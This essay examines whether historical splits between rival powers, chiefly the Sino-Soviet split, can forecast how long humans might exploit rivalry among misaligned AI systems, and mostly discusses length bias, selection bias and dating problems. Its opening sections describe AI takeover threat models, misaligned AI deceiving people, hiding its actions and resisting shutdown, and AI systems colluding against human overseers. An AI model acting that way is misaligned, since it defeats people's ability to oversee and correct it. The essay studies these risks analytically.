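# Historical splits between rival powers as evidence about rivalry among AI systems: the limits of the comparison

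## Why would anyone use old power struggles to forecast rivalry among AI systems?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system might give false information, hide what it is doing or resist shutdown to keep pursuing those goals, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks. The review defines "loss of control" as scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree a great deal about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible, and others think outcomes as severe as human extinction are possible.

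Many of the best-known AI takeover stories feature a single dominant system. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that humanity would be safer in a multipolar future, where several powers or AI systems hold comparable power and none dominates. In their example, each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing human values. A single winner would then have only a ten percent chance of being on humanity's side, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be. Even if most of the systems were misaligned, humans might keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. They also warn that humans could become civilian casualties of a long war between machines.

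A multipolar situation may never arise. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the leading AI permanently disempowers the next one whenever AT < LT + DT, where AT is the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, LT is how far the rival lags behind it, and DT is the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. With an average lag of 15 time units, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the probability of a single winner is about 0.003. With a lag of 60 and an attack time of 6, it is close to 1. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally lean towards parameter values that favour a single winner, though they would prefer a multipolar outcome. Everything below assumes that they are wrong, or at least that rivals coexist for a while.

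### Playing rivals against each other

If several misaligned systems coexisted, humans might try to exploit their differences. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, an online essay, describes this hope before rejecting it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most of the mental work people can do.) The argument is that systems whose goals conflict with humanity's probably also have goals that conflict with each other's, and they owe each other no loyalty. People could therefore have one system supervise another, and arrange the incentives so that each gains more by exposing the other than by conspiring with it. Whether the systems would instead side with each other against humans is a separate, large dispute. But even someone who accepts the hope needs to ask how long the opportunity would last.

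Three terms make that question clearer. A split is a conflict of interest between two powers, or two AI systems, that might otherwise confront a third party together. An opening is the period in which the third party could gain by siding with one of them or playing them off against each other. Usable time is the part of the opening that remains after the third party has noticed it, decided what to do and acted.

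The Sino-Soviet split shows how much time can pass between a split and an outside power's use of it. China and the Soviet Union, the two largest communist powers, were already at odds when their troops fought on the Ussuri River on 2 March 1969, though the date the split began is disputed. Burr (2001) recounts in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* that in August the China scholar Allen Whiting told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the crisis gave Washington an opening to Beijing. Historians at the US State Department describe what followed: talks in Warsaw in early 1970, a long interruption after the American invasion of Cambodia, messages through Pakistan, Kissinger's secret trip in July 1971, and Nixon's visit to China on 21–28 February 1972. By then almost three years had passed since the fighting on the Ussuri, and Washington could use only whatever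 time remained in the opening.

If an opening lasts L, and the third party spends n noticing it, d deciding and a acting, then the usable time is L − (n + d + a), or zero if that is negative. The subtraction makes an error in estimating L proportionally larger in the usable time. Suppose the third party needs three years in total to notice, decide and act. A forecaster who expects a five-year opening, when the real one lasts four, overestimates the opening by a quarter but predicts two usable years instead of one, which is double the true figure.

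### Reference class forecasting

Nobody has yet seen powerful misaligned AI systems fall out with each other, so there is no record of such splits. A forecaster can instead use a reference class drawn from elsewhere. A reference class is the set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict a new one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky laid the foundations of this method in 1979, and the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg later turned it into a procedure for large transport projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out three steps, which apply to splits as follows.

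1. Choose a class of similar past cases. Flyvbjerg wants it broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough that the cases really are comparable. For splits, a natural candidate is every pair of powers that a third party might otherwise have faced together and whose interests then came into conflict.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class. Here the outcome is the length of each opening, including the ones that closed before anybody used them.
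3. Compare the new case with the distribution. If half of the past openings had closed within, say, four years, a forecaster with no special knowledge would start from four years and give a range about as wide as the spread of the class.

Notice what is missing from the list. The forecaster makes no attempt to work out the particular events that will lengthen or shorten this particular opening. Kahneman called this the outside view, in contrast to the inside view, which builds a forecast from the details of the case at hand. (People who write about AI have since argued over how far the label should stretch.)

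Kahneman's own example, which Flyvbjerg retells, is a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert replied that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had already known these figures when the team made its estimate, but had not thought to use them. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

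One anecdote is weak evidence, but there is better evidence that inside-view forecasts go wrong. In Flyvbjerg's data, costs exceeded their forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail projects, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4 percent for roads, and the forecasts did not improve over seventy years. There is also some experimental evidence for the remedy. New college students expected on average to do better than 84 percent of their peers. When researchers first asked a similar group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, the average self-rating was 20 percent lower, though still too high. None of this tests the method on anything like a diplomatic opening. Unlike a railway, a split between powers has no budget, no opening day and no record of hundreds of similar cases.

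Flyvbjerg acknowledges two weaknesses in reference class forecasting. Choosing the right class is harder when precedents are scarce, as with the introduction of new and unfamiliar technologies. A forecast based on precedents may also miss extreme outcomes that lie outside all of them. Rivalry among AI systems is highly exposed to both problems. Still, the method was designed to correct people's overconfidence in their own plans, so it applies to a plan to play AI systems off against each other.

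### Who already reasons about AI this way

People argue about AI from history, usually without statistics. The online essay on mutually misaligned AGIs argues partly from a colonial story. A pre-industrial tribe lives on land that two hostile industrial nations both want, and one of its members offers each nation help against the other. But the nations talk to each other much more often and more easily than either talks to the tribe, so each learns of the scheme. The offer loses its value, and the nations strike a bargain at the tribe's expense.

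In the discussion of *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, a reader objects to the account of colonisation. The reader says that rival colonisers mostly fought each other while tribes picked sides, and that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. The reader suspects that the choice of ally was part of the reason. Someone replies by asking how often the colonised came out ahead by playing both sides. That is the right question, but answering it requires counting comparable cases, which neither of them had done.

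Another argument uses reference classes more explicitly, comparing the distribution of power among AI agents to that of wealth among individuals, power among nations and revenue among businesses. Most such cases follow something like a Pareto distribution, where a few holders have a great deal and most have little, but one holder rarely has more than about 80 percent of the total. By this argument, a single AI agent facing competitors of comparable power is unlikely to be able to take over the world. Some chance remains because revolutions, which do happen, are also a reasonable reference class. The resulting estimate is a chance of perhaps 10 percent that AI brings about a catastrophic takeover in the next fifty years.

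This argument gives some reason to take multipolar situations seriously, but it is little help in judging whether humans would get a chance to exploit a rivalry. A list of shares at one moment looks the same whether the largest holders are enemies or partners. It also contains no durations, so even someone who accepts the whole argument can't tell whether such a chance would last hours or years.

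Other writers collect precedents for disaster. *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* looks at conquests by very small forces. Afonso, for example, usually had only about a thousand European soldiers and fought larger armies, yet by 1513 he had carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. A much longer catalogue, from 2026, lists thirteen ways artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could go wrong and gives historical cases of similar harm for each. It concludes that fears about superintelligence follow patterns that recur throughout history, in which a weaker group lets a more capable force inside its defences, trusts rules or shared interests to restrain it, and then cannot get rid of it.

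Several of the catalogue's cases involve splits, and some should worry anyone who hopes to exploit one. Cortés recruited the Aztecs' discontented subjects, and Pizarro arrived during an Inca civil war, so in both conquests the dangerous newcomer profited from division among the locals. In 1644 the Ming general Wu Sangui joined the Manchus against the rebels who had taken Beijing. The allies beat the rebels, but the Manchus then kept the capital and founded a dynasty. The late Ottoman Empire, by contrast, benefited from rivalry among stronger powers. It survived for decades after losing its strength, largely because each of the great powers preferred a weak Ottoman state to the risk that a rival would take Constantinople.

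A collection like this shows that such things can happen, but not how often they do. The compiler was looking for cases that illustrate a danger, and would have had little reason to include a weak party that played two strong ones against each other and quietly survived.

### What a forecast of duration needs

A forecaster who uses old splits to estimate a time in months or hours for AI must make four assumptions, and an error in any one of them is enough to spoil the estimate.

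The sample must include splits regardless of how long they lasted. If long ones are overrepresented because they are easier to remember or to find in books, the average will be too high. Whoever dates the start and end of each opening must also rely on what people could have known at the time. Otherwise, the lengths will reflect what historians know now more than the chances statesmen had.

AI systems may also decide far faster than governments do. Dividing a historical duration by the ratio of the two speeds corrects for this only if the rivals' speed of decision determined how long the opening lasted. If it did, and AI systems decide a thousand times faster, an opening of three years becomes one of about 26 hours.

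Finally, the new rivals have to be similar in kind to the old ones. The Soviet Union could not copy itself, or save its government in March 1969 and restore it later with its aims and memory intact, as might be done with an AI system. Two AI systems may also share training data, methods or even a parent model, which would give them a closer common origin than the Soviet Union and China had. If these differences affect how long rivals stay divided, even a complete and perfectly dated list of human splits would contain the wrong cases for forecasting rivalry among AI systems.

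## Do the splits that people remember last longer than the ones they forget?

They probably do. But the lengths on record can still be too short, because using an opening tends to end it.

The National Interest's *Getting Smart About Dividing America's Adversaries*, a policy article, gives Nixon and Kissinger's use of the Sino-Soviet dispute as the most spectacular American success at dividing adversaries. Its next example is from 1940–41, when Britain and the United States kept Spain neutral. People know about these cases because the opportunity lasted long enough for a government to notice it and because that government profited, so they are not a random sample.

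A forecaster who averages the lengths of such splits faces two distortions besides the overrepresentation of long ones. Collections of exploited splits leave out those that closed before anyone could act, which also raises the average. Exploitation lowers it, because a split is measured only until someone makes a deal.

### Length bias

Length bias is the overestimate that arises when long-lasting cases are more likely to enter the sample than short ones. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) introduces it with a passenger who reaches a bus stop at an arbitrary moment. A long gap between buses takes up more of the day than a short one, so the passenger is more likely to arrive during a long gap. Similarly, if someone picks a year and asks which powers were at odds in it, a long split is more likely to be included than a short one.

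Write T for the length of a split and E for an average over all splits, including forgotten ones. If the chance of being remembered is proportional to T, the average length of the remembered splits is

E[T²] / E[T].

This is never smaller than the true average E[T], and equals it only if all splits last equally long. Arratia and colleagues also prove the stronger result that remembered lengths exceed any given threshold at least as often as true lengths do. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper that uses the same mathematics for gaps in AI systems' knowledge, gives an equivalent form, E[T] × (1 + CV²). CV is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, so the bias grows with the spread of the lengths. If a split's chance of ending stays the same however long it has lasted, the lengths follow an exponential distribution, so CV is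 1 and the remembered average is exactly twice the true one.

Suppose there were five splits, lasting 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12 years. Their mean is 4 years and their median is 2. Weighting each split by its length gives this:

| Length | Share of all splits | Share of remembered splits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year (two cases) | 40% | 10% |
| 2 years | 20% | 10% |
| 4 years | 20% | 20% |
| 12 years | 20% | 60% |

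The mean for remembered splits is 166/20, or 8.3 years. The median is distorted even more, rising from 2 years to 12. This matters because a reference class forecast would naturally start from the median.

Effects of this size occur in real data. In *Relay Races and Revolving Doors*, Downey used data on US federal prison inmates to estimate the sentences that courts hand down. The average sentence was 3.6 years, but the average among people in prison on a given day was almost 13. About 45 percent of sentences were shorter than a year, but people serving them made up less than 5 percent of the inmates on a given day.

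Observing for longer reduces the overestimate. Downey calculates that somebody who spent 13 months in prison would meet inmates with an average sentence of about 10 years, which is still far too high but closer to the true average. The chance that a stay of length y overlaps with a sentence of length x is proportional to x + y, so differences in x matter less as y grows. For the five splits, a historian who lists every split under way at some point in a four-year period would expect an average length of about 6.2 years. With a twenty-year period, the figure falls to 4.7. This is a reason to prefer surveys of a whole century to studies of one war.

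Nobody seems to have measured how the fame of a split depends on its length, but there are reasons to expect longer splits to be better known. *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) describes length-biased samples of textile fibres, and of shoppers, whom interviewers are more likely to catch the longer they stay in the mall. Ambassadors and journalists likewise have more chances to notice a long split. A long split also has more time to do damage, as longer wars kill more people, and damage tends to make a split better known. But fame surely doesn't grow in strict proportion to length, because everybody who follows world politics will have heard of a quarrel that lasted twenty years, and another twenty can't make it twice as well known.

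### A list of dead states

The best evidence that historical datasets have this problem comes from work on how long states last. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) applied survival analysis, the statistics of times until death or failure, to premodern states. According to Washington State University, where one of the researchers works, the study covered 324 states over five millennia. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after its formation and then levelled off, so young states looked unusually safe.

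Wand (2024) offers another explanation in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*. Perhaps many states did die young, but left so little behind that they never got onto the list. Wand also points out that researchers may classify a short-lived state as an uprising or a revolutionary interlude, as could happen with the eleven-year Commonwealth of England. Seshat, one of the two databases that Scheffer and colleagues used, mostly samples history every 100 years, so a state that began at a random date and lasted eleven years would have only an 11 percent chance of existing at a sampling date. For states that lasted up to a century, the chance of inclusion is therefore proportional to how long they lasted, unless researchers deliberately add the short-lived cases.

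Wand's model has two parts. The first is a constant risk of ending, which makes the number of states that reach age t fall off as exp(−λs·t). The second is a chance of entering the dataset that starts at zero and approaches certainty as a state gets older, 1 − exp(−λp·t). Here λs is the rate at which states end and λp the rate at which they leave enough traces for researchers to include them. Multiplying the two gives the pattern that researchers should see:

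exp(−λs·t) − exp(−(λp + λs)·t).

This curve rises from zero to a peak and then declines, much like the distribution of recorded lifespans, which peaks at around 200 years. So a list of states could make young states look safer than older ones even if their youth gave them no protection.

Wand compared the two explanations using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score for how well a model fits, where lower is better. The ageing model of Scheffer and colleagues scored about 1.1 points lower on their own database, MOROS, a difference Wand calls negligible. Its lead was slightly larger on Seshat. Both models have the same number of parameters, so neither benefits from extra flexibility. Wand presents the comparison as an illustration of the danger, not a refutation.

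The model also implies that the average recorded lifespan equals the true average multiplied by one plus the share of states missing from the record. If half of all states are missing, the recorded average is one and a half times the true one, and it approaches double as the missing share approaches 100 percent.

It is still unclear how much of young states' apparently low risk of collapse is real. Washington State University reports that the researchers found a similar pattern in Europe, the early Americas and China. If lost records fully explained the pattern, we would expect it to weaken where documentation is best, and China's dynasties are comparatively well documented. However, *Cliophysics*, a study of how long African polities last, finds that in some countries the risk starts high, falls, and later rises again. An older analysis of 42 empires found no effect of age in either direction,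 though a modest shortage of short-lived empires would be hard to detect with so few cases.

The rules for compiling a list of states also affect their average lifespan. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) covers more than 440 states, of which the survival analysis used the premodern ones. To qualify, a state needed institutions that could function without the ruler's charisma. That is a sensible definition, but it presumably excludes some realms that fell apart when their conqueror died. Kemp also left out 30 polities whose statehood or dates were too uncertain. These include the Maya and the Papal States, which were long-lived, so not every exclusion raises the average.

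None of this gives a figure for splits between powers. But historians may have no record of many short-lived states, even though states build palaces and collect taxes. A quarrel between two governments that ended within a month leaves much less evidence than a state does.

### Counting only the splits that somebody used

A collection of exploited splits would mislead a forecaster even if historians remembered every such case perfectly, because it leaves out the splits that no third party managed to exploit.

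*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) illustrates this problem with the belief that repressing workers helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and found controls on labour in all of them. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth per person between 1960 and 1982. Among the East Asian countries, repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Across the wider set, where slow-growing countries repressed their workers as often as fast-growing ones, it accounted for 7 percent, and the relationship was slightly negative.

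Another of Geddes's tests is closer to the case of splits. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, chiefly from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that military defeats and foreign threats contributed to virtually all outbreaks of revolutionary crisis. Geddes instead started with defeats, in Latin American countries whose social structure fitted Skocpol's theory. Of eight serious defeats, only one, Bolivia's in 1935, was followed by a revolution within twenty years. Two revolutions had no such defeat before them. Geddes doesn't regard this as a definitive refutation, since the cases were not a random sample and defeat is a crude measure of foreign threat. Still, a study that started with revolutions would miss the seven defeats that weren't followed by one.

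Similarly, in a study that begins with exploited splits, the third party will always have had enough time. If an outside power again needs three years to notice, decide and act, it can use only two of the five splits, the ones that lasted 4 and 12 years. These last 8 years on average, twice the mean for all five, and leave an average of 5 usable years. The average usable time across all five is only 2 years, and three of them leave none. A study of exploited splits therefore overstates how long openings last and omits the most likely outcome, which is that the split ends before anyone can exploit it.

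Including failed attempts is an improvement. *The power to divide*, Crawford's 2021 book on attempts to split or neutralise hostile coalitions, covers eight cases from around the two world wars, and half of them are failures. Germany failed to detach Japan from its allies in 1915–16, for example, and Britain and France failed to neutralise Italy in the years up to 1940. But in all eight cases a government did try, so the set could not include a rift that closed while diplomats were still arguing over whether it was real. That is reasonable for a book about when concessions to one adversary succeed in pulling it away from others. It becomes a problem only if somebody uses the cases to estimate how often an opening lasts long enough to use.

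Geddes thinks studies of this kind are ideal for working out in detail how something comes about and for finding possible causes to test later. A study of the opening to China, for example, can reveal a good deal about back channels and what each side wanted. But forecasters have to generalise, so selection bias is a problem for them. *Insights and Pitfalls*, a later review of the debate over this bias, argues that qualitative researchers should care about it even when they have no interest in generalising.

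### Exploitation as a cause of ending

The errors described so far make openings look too long. Openings can also look too short, because a third party that exploits one usually ends it. Once one rival has made a deal with the third party, it has less to gain from a second offer, and the other rival has a reason to retaliate or make concessions. Nixon's visit in February 1972 shows that the chance to approach Beijing lasted until then, but not how much longer it would have lasted if he hadn't gone.

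Exploitation and natural closing can be treated as competing causes of an opening's end. Suppose openings close by themselves at a rate of 0.1 a year, because the rivals reconcile or one of them collapses. Left alone, they would last 10 years on average. Suppose also that outside powers exploit them at a rate of 0.3 a year. Openings then end at a combined rate of 0.4 a year, so their average observed length is 1/0.4, or 2.5 years. A historian who took 2.5 years as the natural life of an opening would underestimate it by a factor of four.

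Dropping the exploited cases doesn't help, because with constant rates the openings that closed by themselves also last 2.5 years on average. Outsiders usually exploited the longer ones before they could close. The solution is to keep all the cases and divide the number of natural closings by the total years the openings lasted. Out of 100 such openings, 75 end in exploitation and 25 close naturally, after a total of 250 years open. Dividing 25 by 250 recovers the natural closing rate of 0.1 a year, which gives the potential average of 10 years.

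This correction assumes that outside powers don't choose which openings to exploit by how long they are likely to last, but they may well do so. If governments mostly approach rivals whose quarrel looks deep and lasting, the openings left to close on their own will mostly come from shallow quarrels, and even the corrected estimate of how long openings last will be too short.

Exploitation lowers the remembered average length of openings, while length bias raises it. If openings close naturally at a constant rate c and are exploited at a constant rate e, and people remember them in proportion to how long they lasted, the remembered average is 2/(c + e) and the potential average, without exploitation, is 1/c. The two are equal when e = c, so the remembered average is too long if fewer than half of all openings end in exploitation and too short if more than half do. With the rates above, it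 is 5 years, half the potential average.

Most quarrels between partners probably pass without any outsider profiting from them. If so, the average length of the splits people remember overstates how long splits usually last. Nobody has done the count that would settle this.

### What a fair list would need

To make a fair list, the compiler would have to choose the pairs of powers and the period in advance, include every rift that began between them in that period, and follow each one to its end. Rifts that the two sides repaired within weeks would count as much as those that lasted decades.

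Researchers on international crises have done something similar. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, introduced a dataset of disputes that fall just short of a crisis because one essential element is missing. Lobell, James and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Near Crises and Escalation in World Politics*, use near crises to study why some disputes escalate and others don't. Both projects concern disputes that might lead to fighting, so a month of cool relations between two allies would often be too minor to count even as a near crisis. But they show that scholars can collect events that came to little if they decide beforehand to include them.

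Researchers also need to fix the study's closing date in advance. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that inflation would come under control as competing groups learned that their struggle was futile. His case study of Chile ended in 1961, just after a stabilisation programme had brought inflation down to 5 and then 10 percent. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anybody had learned the lesson. A history of the Sino-Soviet split that stopped at Nixon's visit would have a similar weakness.

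Some splits will still be going on when the study closes. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) notes that excluding unfinished cases can bias a sample. If the 12-year split among the five were unfinished and the compiler dropped it, the mean would fall from 4 years to 2. The compiler should instead keep the split and record its length so far as a minimum.

If we know how likely each case was to be included in an existing list, weighting it by the inverse of that probability could help correct the list. Downey tried this on university classes, which average about 35 students when each class is counted once but about 93 when students are asked how big their classes are, because large classes contain more students. The inverse weights recovered the true distribution fairly well from a simulated sample of 500 student reports, though they gave slightly too few small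 classes.

The same correction would be very fragile for splits. If three remembered splits lasted 12, 12 and 4 years, and the chance of being remembered is proportional to length, the corrected mean is 7.2 years. Adding one split that ended after a month lowers the corrected mean to about four months, because that split gets 144 times the weight of a twelve-year one. The whole estimate would depend on whether someone happened to find it. No weighting can account for a kind of split that has no chance of getting onto the list.

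Archives could supply part of the missing evidence. A historian might take two allied governments whose files are largely open, count every serious quarrel in them, and check what share of the quarrels of each length appears in general histories. This would test the assumed link between how long a quarrel lasts and whether it is remembered, at least for that pair. Scholars would still have to agree on what counts as a quarrel, and existing databases of rivalries differ even on much larger conflicts. Governments that open their files may also quarrel differently from those that don't.

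The hardest cases are partners who hide their disputes from a common adversary, since they have good reason to keep a short rift quiet and may settle it without writing much down. The adversary's archive is a poor substitute for the partners' records. Even complete files in Washington on Moscow and Beijing would cover only the rifts that someone there noticed or heard about later.

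## When did a split begin and end, and who could have known at the time?

Even a complete list of splits would need a start and end date for each one, and historians often disagree about both. Reasonable choices of dates make the Sino-Soviet split anywhere from 3 to 33 years long. Much of the disagreement comes from historians dating different things. Two governments can be at odds for years before anyone else can tell, and it may be even longer before an outsider can do anything about it.

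### Five dates

A third party that hopes to exploit a split should keep five dates apart:

1. The rivals' interests diverge.
2. Insiders know. Leaders on at least one side recognise that the conflict is serious.
3. Outsiders could reasonably know. A competent observer with the evidence of the time would think a lasting conflict more likely than not.
4. Outsiders can act. At least one rival would respond to an approach, and the third party has some way of making one.
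5. The opening closes. The rivals reconcile, one of them collapses, or neither has any more use for outside help.

Any two of these five dates give a duration, so a single split has ten possible durations. A quarrel starts when interests diverge, but the opening it creates starts only when outsiders can act. The dates can also come in a different order. For example, a rival might welcome an offer before anyone outside suspects a split, so no offer is made.

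### Dating the Sino-Soviet split

Lüthi's *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008), which draws on archives from both sides, treats everything before 1956 as background. In February 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev denounced his predecessor, Stalin, while Mao Zedong was turning to economic policies modelled on Stalin's. Relations were already bitter in private. Ford's *The CIA and Double Demonology* (1998) cites Mao's minutes of a September 1956 conversation in which he told Yugoslav communists that Stalin had seriously harmed the Chinese party.

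Others would date the start of the split to 1960. Xia, Mastny and colleagues (2008), in a roundtable on *The Sino-Soviet Split*, point to articles published that April for the 90th anniversary of Lenin's birth, which showed how deep the antagonism was. Three months later Khrushchev recalled the Soviet experts working in China, which extended the dispute from the two Communist parties to the two states.

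The Sino-Soviet split could be dated to 1963, because the breach was by then both deliberate and public. Mao had decided by that year to provoke a complete break, according to *Mao, Khrushchev, and China's Split with the USSR* (Roberts, Levine and colleagues, 2010). *The Sino-Soviet split* (2010), a chapter in a history of the Cold War edited by Leffler and Westad, describes the alliance as breaking up slightly earlier, by 1962. A later possible date is March 1969, when the two countries fought on their border. Roberts thinks that only then did the outside world see the full bitterness of the quarrel.

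There are two main candidates for the end of the Sino-Soviet split. One is Nixon's visit in February 1972, which led to what H-Diplo (2021), reviewing a history of the years 1959–1973, calls a "quasi-alliance" between the United States and China. The other is the reconciliation between China and the Soviet Union, which Mao's successors began a few years after his death and which culminated in Mikhail Gorbachev's summit with Deng Xiaoping in Beijing in May 1989.

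| Start | Length if it ended in 1972 | Length if it ended in 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956: Khrushchev denounces Stalin | 16 years | 33 years |
| 1960: Soviet experts leave China | 12 years | 29 years |
| 1963: the breach is public | 9 years | 26 years |
| 1969: troops fight on the border | 3 years | 20 years |

The longest of these is eleven times the shortest. The middle column measures how long Washington took to make use of the split, and the right-hand column how long Moscow and Beijing took to reconcile. Washington could keep gaining from the rift after 1972, so 1989 is the better end date for an opening as defined here. It may still be somewhat late, because Moscow and Beijing had been drawing closer for years before the summit.

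The dates in book titles don't reliably show when a split began and ended. Donald Zagoria's classic study covers 1956–1961, and Lüthi's history stops in 1966, when relations between the Soviet and Chinese Communist parties collapsed. Both describe how the alliance broke down, so a dataset that used those years would record a split of five or ten years that ended just as the hostility was becoming severe.

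When the split began also depends on what caused it. Lüthi gives most weight to ideological disagreements over economic development, Stalin's legacy and how to deal with the West, which points to a start in the mid-1950s. Sergey Radchenko, one of the reviewers in the roundtable, thinks Mao used ideology to try to supplant Khrushchev. Lüthi replies that Mao's bid for international leadership began only at the end of the 1950s, after the disputes had started. Anyone who thinks the two countries' national interests were incompatible all along could date the split to the treaty negotiations of 1950, when Stalin kept Mao waiting and Mao refused to tour the Soviet Union. Archives haven't settled the matter, and Radchenko (2017), in *The rise and fall of the Sino-Soviet alliance 1949-1989*, judges scholars to be as deeply divided as ever.

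### What Washington knew, and when it could act

US intelligence files are better evidence of when outsiders could reasonably have known about the Sino-Soviet split. Ford, who took part in the debate as a CIA officer, traces the first warnings to April 1952, when analysts noticed differences between Soviet and Chinese propaganda. But there was little hard evidence until about 1960, and the intelligence agencies' joint estimates were cautious. In 1956 the agencies expected no significant weakening of the alliance before the end of 1960. In 1959 they still thought Moscow and Beijing had no feasible alternative to the alliance. In 1960 they predicted that the forces holding the two together would outweigh those dividing them for another five years.

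By 6 December 1960 the agencies had changed their minds and judged that the two sides were unlikely to resolve their basic differences. Their new evidence was the withdrawal of the Soviet experts, a series of furious confrontations at communist gatherings, and secretly acquired copies of letters that the two parties had been circulating. A well-informed outsider could therefore arguably have known of the split by December 1960, though someone without access to secret documents might have needed until 1963.

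Many senior people remained unconvinced that the Soviet Union and China were splitting. President Eisenhower remarked in 1960 that none of the world leaders he had talked to saw a split coming. In August of that year Nixon, then vice president, asked the CIA's acting director whether he was completely sure that the two countries really disagreed. The diplomat George Kennan expected relations to ease in 1962. These doubts were more reasonable than they now look, and Roberts concludes that the sceptics had some justification. Lüthi himself calls 1961–62 an "ambiguous truce", during which the Soviet Union sent China substantial food aid, and Moscow was willing to try for better relations as late as March 1966.

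It is harder to say when Washington could have acted. Officials at a State Department planning meeting in January 1962 took the possibility of a permanent split seriously, apparently for the first time, and in 1963 some officials hinted in speeches at less hostility towards China. Then Lyndon Johnson became president and the Vietnam War took priority. Washington took major steps only under Nixon and Kissinger. Ford treats this largely as a story of policymakers lagging behind their analysts.

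However, an approach to Beijing could succeed only if China was willing. China opened secret channels to Washington during the Vietnam War, but it did so to keep the American war against North Vietnam limited. From 1966 the Cultural Revolution left the country isolated. After the clashes of March 1969, Soviet threats of attack, including nuclear attack, gave China a major reason to seek better relations with the United States. This makes 1969 the most plausible start for an opening to Beijing, though nobody can know how Mao would have answered a serious offer in 1964.

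The date also depends on which rival the third party approaches and on who the third party is, so a single split can offer several opportunities of different lengths. Khrushchev was seeking better relations with the United States by 1959, so Washington may have had a possible partner in Moscow a decade before it had one in Beijing. North Vietnam, which depended on both the Soviet Union and China, was playing one off against the other in the 1960s, even though its leaders would have preferred the two to cooperate.

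### How dating changes the statistics

Political scientists who study large sets of rivalries have the same trouble. A common rule ends a rivalry once the two states have gone a set time without a militarised dispute, meaning a threat, display or use of force. Bennett (1997), in *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816-1992*, objects that this misses the true end of most rivalries, because it doesn't show when the states settled what they were quarrelling about. He added the requirement that public documents or statements show a settlement. When he applied the new rule to an existing list of rivalries, some end dates changed significantly. He then tested a model of why rivalries end and got different results with the new dates.

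The list of states stayed the same, but changing the definition of an ending altered the findings. Any attempt to explain or predict how long openings last may therefore depend on the definition it uses.

The rivals themselves may disagree about whether their quarrel is over. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson (2008), in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, give the example of Peru and Ecuador. Peru believed that its victory in 1941 had settled their border, Ecuador did not, and they fought again in 1995. Greece and Turkey resolved their tensions in the 1930s and fell out again over Cyprus after the mid-1950s. Someone compiling a list of rivalries could record this either as one rivalry lasting more than a century or as two shorter ones, and the choice would change the average duration of the rivalries listed.

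Scholars disagree about which pairs of states were rivals. *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End* (Cox, 2010) reports a comparison of six rivalry databases by Colaresi and colleagues. The largest listed 290 rivalries, and only 23 of them, or 8 percent, appeared in all six, though some of the cases that didn't match overlapped in part. Most of the databases count disputes, while Colaresi and colleagues ask whether decision-makers saw the other state as a threatening competitor. American forces repeatedly intervened in Haiti, so the largest database counts the United States and Haiti as rivals, but Colaresi and colleagues' database does not.

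A list of splits between partners is unlikely to be any tidier, since partners can fall out without sending a single soldier anywhere.

Starting dates are also a problem. One of Bennett's earlier definitions required five militarised disputes over 25 years. Cox notes that Bennett later stopped treating two states as rivals until they had had the required number. This change removes a distortion that arises when a compiler dates every rivalry from its first dispute but lists only pairs that went on to have five. No rivalry on such a list can have ended before its fifth dispute, yet nobody at the time of the first dispute could have known that four more would follow.

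Colaresi and colleagues date rivalries only by what decision-makers perceived at the time. The Soviet Union may now look like a much weaker competitor than it seemed during the Cold War, but that doesn't change how they date the rivalry. This is a sensible rule for avoiding hindsight, but it is hard to follow once the outcome is known.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this hindsight bias in 1975 in three experiments with students in Israel. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003) describes the first experiment in full. Each student read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that broke out in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group saw four possible outcomes and no hint of which had happened. Four other groups read the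 same text plus a sentence giving one of the outcomes as the true one. For three of those four groups, the sentence was false. Everyone then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the description.

Students who didn't know the result of the war gave a British victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2 percent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, the reported outcome seemed more likely to students who had read the report, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and it made no difference whether the report was true.

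The outcome students believed in also affected which facts they thought mattered. One fact in the text was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

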